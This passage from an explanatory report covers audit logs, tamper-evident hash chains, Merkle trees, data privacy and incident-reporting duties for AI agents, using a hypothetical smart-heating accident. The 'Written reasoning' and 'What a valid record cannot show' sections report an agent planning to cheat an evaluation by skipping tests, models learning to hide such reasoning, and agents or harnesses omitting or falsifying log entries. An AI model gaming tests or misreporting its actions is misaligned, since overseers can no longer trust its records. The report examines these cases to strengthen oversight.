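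A presumption can change the incentive in a similar way, but under existing EU law a company that had no duty to keep records, and kept none, faces no automatic presumption of defect. The Expert Group's 2019 proposal would have covered such a company. If a log was missing, the court would presume whatever the log should have helped to prove, unless the company showed otherwise. In the group's example, two self-driving cars crash after exchanging signals about which should enter a lane first. One owner refuses to disclose her car's log, so the court presumes that her car signalled the other to go first and then went itself.

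Under that rule, a court could presume that the agent had no good reason to treat the flat as empty. The vendor could rebut this, for instance with the valve's memory or the model company's copy. A vendor with no log would be worse off than one whose log showed a sound decision, which reverses the present incentive. The group also proposed joint liability for companies that cooperate on closely linked products, if the victim can show that one of the parts caused the harm but not which. Each company would then want a record showing that its part did not cause the harm. Joint liability might not help the tenant, though, because a hub and a valve that merely share a radio standard may not be linked closely enough.

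Even with presumptions, the parties would argue about which records ought to exist unless the law set out a fixed list of fields like the one above. Presumptions also apply only when someone sues, so a regulator should be able to fine companies that don't keep the records. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) predicts that legislators will wait for an accident before they require audit trails across industries, which would leave companies to add recorders to equipment already in use.

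### Written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the Singapore Consensus recommends that developers log this reasoning, including rejected plans. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning revealed a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping tests. But they warn that such text can mislead, and cite research showing that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour.

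At the second and third levels, companies should therefore keep any reasoning the agent writes, but investigators should treat it as one more output. If the heating agent wrote, "No movement, so the tenant is probably out," that sentence would be evidence of what the model produced at 22:14, but weaker evidence of why it chose "empty". It could never replace the complete input.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* offers a partial check on an agent's account of its actions. Separate programs record the agent's commands and the files it changes, and another program compares these records with the account. This can expose an agent that reports an action it never took, but it can't verify the agent's reasons. Zhao accepts that the intent behind an action may be impossible to determine even when every record exists. The tenant could win without proving intent, because the claim depends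 on what information the system used, what it did to the valve, and whether a safer design would have kept the flat warm.

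## Protect the record from tampering and from misuse

If the records of the January night had all fourteen fields, the investigator could find most of the answers in them. But the hub vendor would have written most of the entries and stored them on its own servers, so the tenant would need a way to check that nobody had changed them. The tenant might also worry about who else could read them.

### Hash chains

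A cryptographic hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 32 bytes, whether the input is one log entry or a whole film. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a very different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from that entry's text and the previous entry's hash, so each hash depends on everything earlier in the log. In the example below, someone at the vendor edits the second entry to hide that the sensor sent nothing. The hashes are made up and have four characters instead of the usual 64.

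| Entry | Text | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22:03:50, last motion reading | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 22:13:50, sensor silent (edited to "motion reading received") | e09a | 41d3 |
| 3 | 22:14:05, command to close the valve | 5b27 | f86c |
| 4 | 22:14:06, valve closed | 3d90 | a712 |

Nobody touched entries 3 and 4, but their hashes no longer match either. An investigator who recalculates the chain finds that the mismatch starts at entry 2.

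A hash chain doesn't protect its newest entry, because no later hash depends on it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the end of the log.

A more serious problem is that whoever controls the log can edit an entry, recalculate every hash after it and replace the stored ones, leaving a consistent chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) explains that a complete rewrite like this can be detected only by comparing the chain with a hash that someone outside has kept.

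### A daily deposit with an outside party

The vendor can therefore deposit the latest hash with an outside party every day. The hash is only 32 bytes, but it covers the whole log up to that moment, so later changes to those entries can be detected. *NovaFabric* (2026) adds an outside timestamp to the record of each AI agent session. It traces the method of linking hashes for timestamping to Haber and Stornetta (1991).

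In the heating case, a midnight deposit would have come less than two hours after the valve closed and eight hours before the flat reached 9 °C. The vendor could have rewritten the 22:14 entry undetected only before midnight, when it had no reason to. A deposit also stops the vendor from showing one version of the log to the tenant and another to a regulator. Each version is consistent by itself, and in Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests only the outside deposit exposed the deception.

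They made their deposits on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many independent computers. At the fees they assumed, 1,000 deposits would cost $2.30 on a low-cost chain and $6,885 on Ethereum's main chain. A daily deposit for a year would cost about 84 cents or about $2,500. They recommend a blockchain mainly for disputes between parties who never agreed on anyone to trust, and accept that a timestamping service may otherwise be cheaper and simpler. A regulator could name the timestamping service for heating systems.

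### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a chain, an investigator needs every later entry, or at least its hash, up to the next deposit. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. With eight entries, the software hashes each one, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats this step to get two hashes and then one, called the root, which the vendor deposits with an outside party.

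Suppose the tenant's expert wants to check that entry 3 was in the log when the vendor lodged the root:

1. The vendor supplies entry 3 and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8.
2. The expert hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4.
3. The expert combines that result with the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and then with the joint hash of entries 5 to 8.
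4. If the final result equals the lodged root, entry 3 is unchanged. If anyone has altered it, the result will be different.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. At 2,000 events a day, the heating system makes 730,000 entries a year. A log must double 20 times from a single entry to hold that many, so the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) developed the method for logs that keep growing. Their prototype needed 3 KB of data to prove that an event was in a log of 80 million events, whereas a hash chain might need 800 MB.

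Recent tests match the arithmetic. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 agent actions. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) also reports 14 hashes for a log of that size, but its proofs averaged 1,006 bytes because the program stored the hashes as text, which takes more space.

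The short proof also protects privacy, since the expert can check the 22:14 command without reading the other 729,999 entries. But a motion sensor has few possible readings, so an outsider could hash each one and see which matches. Adding a long random number to every entry before hashing it prevents this.

Crosby and Wallach also showed how to prove that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. They stress that somebody has to ask for these proofs: "If the log is never examined, then tampering cannot be detected." A regulator that collects 50,000 roots a day but never checks one against a log therefore offers little protection.

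### Signing keys and secure hardware

A digital signature shows which device produced an entry. The device holds a secret number, its private key, and uses it to sign each entry. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create one. If the valve signs its entries, the hub vendor can't invent or change one, such as "position: closed, 22:14:06", without the valve's key. Every valve needs its own key, because a thief who extracted a shared key from one valve could forge entries for all the others.

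A signing key is safer in a secure chip than in ordinary memory, because the chip does the signing itself and keeps the key inside. Some chips, called trusted platform modules, also hash each program as the device starts. They can then sign these hashes together with a fresh random number from whoever is checking, so the device can't reuse an old answer. This process, remote attestation, could show that the vendor was running the model version it claims.

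*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* reports a small test of the idea. The checker accepted a normal system, flagged one in which the model's hash had been replaced, and rejected an old answer and a forged record of the outcome. The test used a software imitation of the chip, so it shows that the procedure works but not that a real device would resist an attack. According to the paper, the method also moves trust to the chip's maker rather than removing the need for it. Pasquier and colleagues point out that connected devices may not have such hardware.

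The device that carries out a command can sign a receipt for it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that every service an AI agent uses should sign such receipts, encrypt them so that only the agent's owner can read them, and publish them in a public log. In the flat, a receipt from the valve would be evidence that didn't come from the hub vendor. But the agent's owner might be the landlord or the vendor, and then the tenant couldn't read the receipt. The unencrypted part would also show that a particular valve had received a command, and the timing of commands can suggest when people are at home. Figuera reports that no service had adopted the system by mid-2026, since services gain nothing by issuing receipts.

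### Measured costs

The tests suggest that these protections don't take too much computing power for cheap devices. In one test, *AuditWeave* (2026) found that hash-chaining an event took 93 times as long as adding it to a plain list but was still very fast. In the table, µs means millionths of a second and ms means thousandths.

| Source | What the software does | Cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
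| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Hash chain, Merkle tree, preparing outside deposits | 48 µs and 512 bytes per event, against 20 µs and 272 bytes for a plain log | Apple computer, mostly simulated events |
| *AuditWeave* | Hash chain | About 22 µs per event | One core of a server-class processor |
| Yağız and colleagues | Merkle tree for device logs | Under 8 µs per entry, with 4.2 MB of memory for 10,000 entries | Workstation, simulated logs |
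| Zhang | Merkle tree, permission checks, saving to disk | 0.7–1.3 ms per action | Desktop computer |
| Figuera | Signed and encrypted receipt | 0.45 ms and 467 bytes per receipt | Laptop |

Even at 1.3 ms per event, 2,000 events a day would take 2.6 seconds of computing. None of these tests ran on a home hub, but a processor 50 times slower would need only about two minutes a day. It is harder to give each device its own key, replace lost keys and pay someone to check the deposits.

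### What a valid record cannot show

An unbroken chain of signed entries can still contain false readings, because a signature does not show that the sensor was right. *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain* (2025) warns that a compromised sensor can send false values with valid signatures. A faulty sensor can do the same without any tampering. The door sensor in the flat would have signed its wrong reading, and a smart meter with a wrong clock, as James Bates suspected his had, would sign the wrong time.

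These methods also do not show that the log is complete, as Zhao proves with a short argument. Suppose an agent takes two permitted actions and one forbidden one, and leaves the forbidden one out of its log. Its log is now identical to the log of an agent that took only the two permitted actions, so nobody can tell the two agents apart from their logs alone.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs one coding agent falsify its own record as the agent worked. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The software's hash chain verified all 28 records, but comparing them with a separate ledger that the software could not write to exposed every one. In a later test with the rules fixed in advance, the same comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about fabricated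 text in 84 unaltered records.

One of their experiments closely resembles the heating case. The software changed a failed test result into a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the log and the model's messages agreed but were both wrong. Only a record of how the test program itself had ended revealed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The hub vendor's code may similarly have turned a missing reading into "no motion" before the agent saw it, without any intent to deceive. A second record has to come from before that step, for example from the hub or the sensor. This reason for needing a second record applies to a heating system too, although the detection rates may not carry over because the coding tasks lasted at most seven minutes.

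The methods also assume that whoever holds the key was honest from the start. A vendor that enters false data from the first day will have an unbroken chain of false entries. Separate keys for the sensor, the hub and the valve make this harder, because several companies would have to enter false data that matched.

### Who could misuse the log

A full audit trail of a home shows how the people in it live. Pasquier and colleagues note that an electricity meter read 100 times a second can sometimes reveal which television channel is on, and that even a daily average can suggest whether anyone is at home. The heating log is far more detailed than a daily average, and a year of its motion readings would show how often the tenant gets up at night, when the carer comes and whether someone stays over.

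Amazon told a US senator in 2022 that its Ring camera business had given police footage 11 times that year without the owner's consent, citing emergencies. However, American courts give some protection to data from inside a home. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court held that the city was conducting a search under the Constitution by collecting electricity readings every 15 minutes, but found the search reasonable, partly because the city was not looking for crimes.

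A landlord with the account password could use the log to look for an unauthorised lodger or show that a tenant has been living elsewhere.

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting and selling data about drivers, including hard braking and late-night trips, without proper consent. Some of the data reached insurers through credit reporting companies. A home insurer might similarly want to know how often a property is empty.

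In 2018, an English court jailed a man for stalking after he listened to his estranged wife through a wall-mounted tablet that controlled their home's heating and lights. A log would let an abusive partner follow someone's movements without a microphone. It could also help the victim prove that the partner had turned off the heating remotely.

A burglar could learn from the log when the flat is usually empty. The vendor's employees could look at it too. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that a Ring employee had watched thousands of recordings from women's bedrooms and bathrooms.

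### Data minimisation

The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. A related rule forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires. Norval and colleagues explain that data can be personal even if it identifies someone only when combined with other data. Valve positions from a flat with one tenant are almost certainly personal data.

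Data minimisation allows an audit trail, but the vendor has to say what each field is for, and a possible future use is not enough. The time of the last motion reading and the sensor's battery level are easy to justify because they help to explain a wrong decision. A year of readings taken every few seconds is much harder to justify, and audio from the same sensor would not belong in a heating log.

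The vendor also needs a legal ground for keeping the log. Consent is a weak ground when the tenant can't refuse the system without giving up the flat. The vendor could rely on its legitimate interest in investigating accidents, but would have to weigh that against the tenant's privacy. A law requiring the log would give the vendor a clearer ground, although courts would examine the law itself. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of almost everyone's communications for six months to two years. A logging law for homes would be easier to defend if it covered only systems that can injure people and barred access to the records until someone needed them for a specific claim.

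### Guests and bystanders

The GDPR doesn't apply to people's purely personal or household activities, so a tenant who checks the app to see whether a friend has arrived is probably exempt, but the vendor and the landlord are not. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the street.

Companies must tell people what personal data they collect, but a guest never opens the app or reads its privacy notice. A guest who asks the vendor for their data will probably get nothing, because a motion sensor doesn't identify who moved. The GDPR lets a company refuse if it can't tell which data belongs to the person asking. Giving the guest the whole evening's log would also reveal what the tenant did.

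Carers and cleaners are at more risk than occasional guests because they come at regular times. An employer could see from the log that a carer left ten minutes early every Thursday. The best way to protect visitors is to avoid recording anything that identifies them, such as the names of their phones on the Wi-Fi network, since the heating agent only needs to detect whether someone is there.

### The American rule for cars

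Under the federal Driver Privacy Act of 2015, crash data belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee. Without a court order or the owner's consent, others may retrieve it only for federal safety investigations, to help emergency services decide on medical treatment, or for road safety research. Investigators and researchers generally may not disclose details that identify the owner or the vehicle.

The rule is clear and easy to apply, but it has two gaps that matter for buildings. It covers only the event data recorder, so it did not protect the data that General Motors collected through its connected services, or the snapshot that the car in *Benavides* sent to Tesla. It also gives passengers and injured pedestrians no control. The people who live in a home should control its log, whoever bought the equipment.

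### Four protective designs

| Design | What it protects against | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Local storage | Browsing by company staff, breaches of a central database | The log disappears if someone resets, steals or burns the hub |
| Short buffer, saved only after a trigger | Long-term profiles of the household | Evidence of any harm that the trigger misses |
| Encryption with divided keys | Anyone who reads the log alone, including its keeper | Speed, and the log itself if too many keys are lost |
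| Access limited by purpose | Use for evictions, insurance prices or marketing | Nothing technical, but it depends on people obeying the rules |

Zhang's system stores the log locally, on the owner's computer, on the principle that people are entitled to a full history of what AI agents did on their own machines. Zhang accepts that the system can't stop someone with full control of that computer from rewriting the log. A daily outside deposit would expose the rewriting, and it can safely leave the home because it contains no readable data. But it would not restore a log that the heating engineer had erased by resetting the hub.

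At 22:14 the next evening, while the tenant was probably still in hospital, a 24-hour buffer would have overwritten the command to close the valve unless a trigger had saved it first. A trigger set off by the sensor going silent would have saved the command that night, but not if the sensor had worked and only the phone and door readings had been wrong.

One way to divide a key is a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To share the secret number 7, a computer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x. The tenant gets the point (1, 10), the vendor gets (2, 13) and an independent ombudsman gets (3, 16). Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore the 7. A single point fits lines that cross the axis at any height, so nobody can work out the secret alone. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around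 like a clock.

In the flat, the tenant and the ombudsman could open the log without the vendor's help. If the tenant were unconscious or dead, the vendor and the ombudsman could open it. The landlord would hold no share. This arrangement is weakest when a partner controls the tenant's phone and therefore has the tenant's share, so the ombudsman should check with the tenant in private before agreeing to open anything.

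Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an operator can release three events out of a thousand without opening the whole log. But they derive these keys from a shared key for each batch of events, so a court that orders the operator to hand over the batch key can read the whole batch. Operators can also use keys to delete data, by destroying them. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain still verifies after the private details are gone. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that erasing data by destroying keys may not satisfy the GDPR in every case.

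Limits on how records may be used need the force of law, because a vendor's privacy policy can't override a court order. New York City's Tenant Data Privacy Act of 2021 is a partial model. It covers electronic entry systems in apartment buildings, generally requires landlords to destroy entry records within 90 days, and forbids them to use the data to harass or evict tenants. A heating system should also record each time someone opens its log and notify the occupants.

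In the heating case, none of these designs keeps the readings from the vendor, because the agent runs in the vendor's cloud. The vendor sees the readings before encryption, and no hash or signature can prove that it later deleted its copy. Running the agent on the hub would avoid this, provided the agent didn't send its queries to an outside model.

### Surveillance or evidence

The argument against such logs is that everyone is certain to lose privacy, while only the few who are injured benefit. If one flat in 50,000 has a serious accident in a year, the other 49,999 households are recorded all year for no benefit. Records also tend to be put to new uses, as General Motors' customers discovered. The people most exposed are often those with the least choice, such as elderly tenants and people in supported housing. Setting a minimum temperature in the valve would protect them without recording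 anything.

The argument for requiring a log is that the system already monitors the tenant. The agent can't infer whether the flat is empty without collecting data about who is there, and the vendor may keep that data for its own purposes. Without a log requirement, the tenant still has no guarantee of privacy, and the vendor decides which evidence to keep. This harms the injured person most, because they have no other record of what the software did.

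The second argument is stronger for systems that can seriously injure people, if the log contains only text, stays encrypted and can be opened only with the occupant's agreement or after an independent check. Those conditions remove most of the everyday risk from landlords, insurers and staff. They also slow access somewhat in an emergency, and investigators may permanently lose a few logs. The argument against logging remains stronger for cameras and microphones, which capture far more than an investigator needs and record visitors identifiably.

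A court can still order someone to open an encrypted log, so evidence kept to explain an accident may end up in a criminal trial or a custody dispute. A legislature could forbid those uses, but that would deny useful evidence to victims of other crimes. People who find the risk of such uses unacceptable should be able to switch the log off, as the Cyber Resilience Act allows for security records. The adults who live in the flat should make that choice, rather than the account holder, and the system should warn them that without the log they may be unable to prove what happened if it harms them.

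## Report the incident and have it investigated

A claim for compensation may help the tenant, but it does nothing for other homes where the same rule about silent sensors still runs. A regulator can compare reports from many homes and get a dangerous product recalled. However, regulators rely heavily on companies to report accidents, and a company usually doesn't have to report one until it learns that its product may have hurt someone.

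### Security incidents in Europe

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited weakness, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the fuller notification.

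Manufacturers file these reports on a single online platform, which alerts national cybersecurity teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the national teams pass some of the information to market surveillance authorities, the bodies that enforce product rules. The duty also covers old products, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. Manufacturers don't have to search their records for past incidents, but Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that the time limit for reporting can start with a customer complaint or a news story.

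Neither kind of event happened in the flat. The vendor would have had to report an intruder who took over the hub, but not its own agent's mistake about whether the tenant was at home. ENISA lists lost availability among the effects of a severe incident, so the tenant's lawyer could argue that the sensor's dead battery caused one by making important data unavailable. But a severe incident must affect the product's security, and a dead battery probably doesn't.

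### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act is closer to what the tenant needs, because it concerns harm to people. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, or two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first, and the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

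The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets these terms in the tenant's favour. It counts a misclassification as an incident and a condition that requires hospital treatment as serious harm. It uses the but-for test for causation, which the agent's classification of the flat as empty would pass. The guidance also describes an incident as a deviation in performance that nobody planned or programmed, so the vendor could argue that its software followed the programmed rule. The guidance's example of misclassification is a good answer to that argument.

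After reporting the incident, the provider must investigate its own system. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the causes. Under the draft guidance, software updates and changes to log files may count as such changes, so even a quick fix could require advance notice.

Sources disagree about when the duty began. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as applicable since 2 August 2026 to systems in the products covered by the first part of Annex I. In the July 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council left Article 73's date unchanged but postponed the article that defines which systems are high-risk, so the duty seems to cover no system yet. Few providers are likely to have to report before December 2027.

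### Reports to American regulators

In the United States, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report dangerous consumer products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). They have 24 hours to report once they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that isn't sure can investigate first, normally for up to ten working days. In 2023, a Los Angeles jury convicted two executives from the appliance maker Gree's American business of failing to report dehumidifiers that caught fire.

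Carmakers and operators of self-driving cars report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) under its Standing General Order. Since June 2025, they have had five days to report the most serious crashes, including those in which someone dies or goes to hospital. The order applies if an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash. The company doesn't have to decide whether the system was to blame, so it can't use doubt about the cause as a reason not to report.

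A manufacturer has to know about a crash to report it. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which closed in April 2024, found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device had deployed. Airbags deploy in about 18% of crashes reported to the police.

Makers of medical devices generally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, or five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes have their own reporting duties. In Europe, medical device law covers most reports about medical devices, and the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights.

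California and New York have separate rules for the developers of the most advanced AI models. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes these rules as covering events such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. A developer in California has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The rules would not cover a model that follows its instructions in answering a badly designed question about a flat.

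### Would anyone have reported the cold flat?

The table lists one more European duty. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, a manufacturer must report an accident caused by its product if someone died or suffered serious effects on their health.

| Duty | Deadline | Would it catch the cold flat? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | No, because security did not fail |
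| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | Probably not, because the system is unlikely to be high-risk |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Without undue delay | Probably, once the maker knows that its product caused the harm |
| CPSC | 24 hours, after a short investigation if needed | Probably, if the flat were in the US and the company had heard about the harm |
| NHTSA order | Five days for serious crashes | No, vehicles only |
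| FDA | Usually 30 days | No, medical devices only |

The two general product safety duties fit best because neither depends on anyone recognising an AI failure. But somebody still has to connect the tenant's illness with the heating. If the tenant blames the boiler, the vendor never hears of an accident and has nothing to report. The hospital would have to report a faulty infusion pump that killed a patient, but it has no such duty for a radiator valve in a patient's home. The CPSC collects emergency department records from a sample of about 100 American hospitals, but a case of hypothermia would lead it to the valve only if a doctor had mentioned the valve in the record.

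A preservation letter that describes the injury, the valve and the command at 22:14 therefore also makes it hard for the companies to deny that they knew about the incident. The tenant's lawyer should also write directly to the regulator, since a vendor may conclude that its product worked as designed and caused no accident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The share could well be higher in homes, where the software may be unable to detect an injury.

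Reporting near misses would give an earlier warning. A tenant in another flat might have woken up cold and opened the valve by hand. A vendor that counted such overrides could have found the rule about silent sensors before anyone went to hospital. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has happened. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI, although other high-risk industries routinely collect theirs.

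### How regulators established the cause in recalled devices

In November 2024, the CPSC announced a recall of about 512,500 smart electric heaters sold under the names Govee and GoveeLife. The companies had received 113 reports of overheating, including seven fires and one minor burn. According to CPSC's *GoveeLife and Govee Smart Electric Space Heaters Recalled* (2024), testing showed that the heaters did not meet UL 1278, a voluntary safety standard, and that their wireless control features created a risk of overheating and fire. The notice doesn't identify who did the testing or describe how it was done.

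This approach compares a product with a written requirement, so nobody has to reconstruct each fire from logs. It is quick, and it can protect half a million households at once. But it shows only that the heaters were dangerous. Someone whose home burned down would still have to prove that the heater started the fire. The approach also needs a standard that covers the hazard. Testing the tenant's valve this way would achieve little unless a standard required it to reopen at a temperature safe for people.

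Owners of the Govee heaters could get a refund by cutting the power cord and sending in a photograph of the destroyed heater. Anyone with an injury claim should have an expert examine the heater before cutting the cord.

Other recalls reveal less about the cause. Four months earlier, Atomi recalled about 99,400 smart heaters because they could turn on by themselves. CPSC's *Atomi Recalls Smart Heaters Due to Fire and Burn Hazards* (2024) records one report of this and no injuries, but doesn't specify whether software, a radio signal or a faulty switch was responsible. The recall went through the CPSC's Fast Track programme, in which a company acts quickly and the agency's staff make no preliminary finding that the product is defective. Forgoing that finding to act quickly is sensible for safety, but it leaves later investigators with little to learn from.

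A company's own tests can find a software hazard before it hurts anyone. Nest made a smoke alarm that people could silence with a wave of the hand. In 2014, the company discovered in its laboratory that people could trigger this feature unintentionally, which could have delayed the alarm in a real fire. Nest recalled about 440,000 alarms and disabled the feature through an update over the internet.

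### What AI incident databases contain

Several organisations run public databases of harm involving AI. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and covers "near harm" as well as harm. A monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, collects cases from the news media and uses a stricter definition of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues explain that because the definitions differ, the databases may capture different events and record different information about them. The AI Incident Database offers several classification systems, but nobody has applied any of them to all its entries.

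A typical entry contains a short summary, the date, the companies involved and links to news reports. The databases are useful for connecting cases that no single investigator was looking at. For example, the Kenwood entry in the AI Incident Database links to a report that the same company's software raised another false gun alert a few weeks later, at Parkville High School. A lawyer could use this kind of link to ask what the company knew about earlier errors.

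The entries rarely contain enough evidence to establish a cause. They also can't show how often a product fails, because they don't record how many people use it without trouble. A case is included only if a journalist finds it interesting or somebody submits it. A pensioner with a cold flat is less newsworthy than a schoolboy held at gunpoint over a packet of crisps, so the heating case would probably never appear.

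Official reports could be better, but their designers disagree about what to ask. Sidhu and colleagues compared three templates. The European Commission's draft has questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, but leaves the root cause to a final report. The OECD's includes questions from the start about whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether several systems interacted, which suits an ambient system better. The Commission's draft also concentrates on harm to users, while the OECD's covers a broader range of people. This difference matters to a tenant, visitor or pupil who never used the system.

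### Investigating to prevent the next accident

Aviation separates investigating an accident from deciding who should pay. Under the international rules, the sole purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent further accidents. In the United States, lawyers can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) report on the probable cause as evidence in a claim for damages, though they can use its investigators' factual reports. The NTSB's finding about the Texas Tesla driver came from this kind of investigation.

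The separation exists because witnesses say less when their words can be used against them. In August 2015, a vintage jet crashed onto a road during the Shoreham airshow in England and killed 11 people. The pilot survived and spoke to the air accident investigators. Sussex Police asked the High Court for his statements, and in 2016 the court refused, because people would be less candid with investigators if their answers could reach the police. It did let the police have film from cameras in the cockpit, whose content did not depend on who might see it later.

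The engineer who wrote the rule about silent sensors would be in a similar position. A safety investigator would want to know whether anyone had proposed a different rule and, if so, why the team rejected it. If the transcript could go straight to the tenant's lawyer, the vendor's lawyers would advise the engineer to answer briefly or not at all. Engineers at other companies, who could have learned from the answer, might then leave the same rule in their products.

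Companies can also try to use a safety investigation to protect their reputation. In 2018, the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company released information about the crash before investigators checked it.

Article 73 mixes the two purposes. The provider must investigate itself and report to an authority that can take action against it, and its report may later become evidence for a claimant. A provider that expects this has a reason to investigate no more thoroughly than it must. The fixed 15-day limit helps because it prevents the provider from delaying its report indefinitely by avoiding a conclusion about the cause.

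Protecting witnesses may deprive injured people of the best account of what happened. Full secrecy would be unfair to the tenant, who has no other way to find out what happened inside the vendor. The Shoreham ruling suggests a better division, in which interviews stay confidential but the injured person gets the logs, test results and other records that existed before the investigation or that don't depend on anyone's candour. A court could still call the engineer to testify.

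### Who should investigate

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, modelled on the NTSB. The case for such a board is strongest where a harm falls under several regulators. A product safety agency knows about heaters, a cybersecurity agency about intruders and a data protection authority about motion readings, but in the flat the fault may lie in how working parts interact. An independent board could investigate the whole chain of events. It could also criticise the regulators, which was one reason Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s.

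Existing regulators can seek a recall based on what they find, while a safety board can usually only make recommendations. Regulators also have the technical knowledge, since finding out why a flat froze requires someone who knows about radiators as well as language models. A new board might also struggle to find enough cases if few people recognise them as AI accidents.

The EU is mostly extending the role of existing bodies. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Office will also receive serious-incident reports. The Office can order a company to keep data and explain its system, and bring in outside experts. It could supervise a home system whose maker also built the model. In the flat, however, the vendor rents its model from another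 company, so a national authority would be in charge and there would be no single investigator, although companies in this position need one most.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for specialist inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving cars. Their purpose is to reduce risk, and expressly not to establish blame or liability. The Act doesn't cover buildings.

A board that investigates AI accidents would need a statute that protects its independence and gives it access to records. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which reviewed cyberattacks, had no such statute. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021, and it could not compel evidence. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating the hacking of American telecoms companies.

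The Dutch Safety Board, which already investigates accidents in almost any sector, offers a middle course. It has reported on automation in cars and on security flaws in software. In 2015, it reported that the danger of carbon monoxide accidents in homes was underestimated, and called for certification of the people who install and maintain boilers, which the Netherlands has since made compulsory. A board like this could take on AI accidents by hiring a few specialists, and would not have to decide first whether a flat was cold because of a heating failure or an AI failure. Regulators would keep the power to seek recalls, and would refer cases to the board when several companies' products were involved or nobody could explain the harm.
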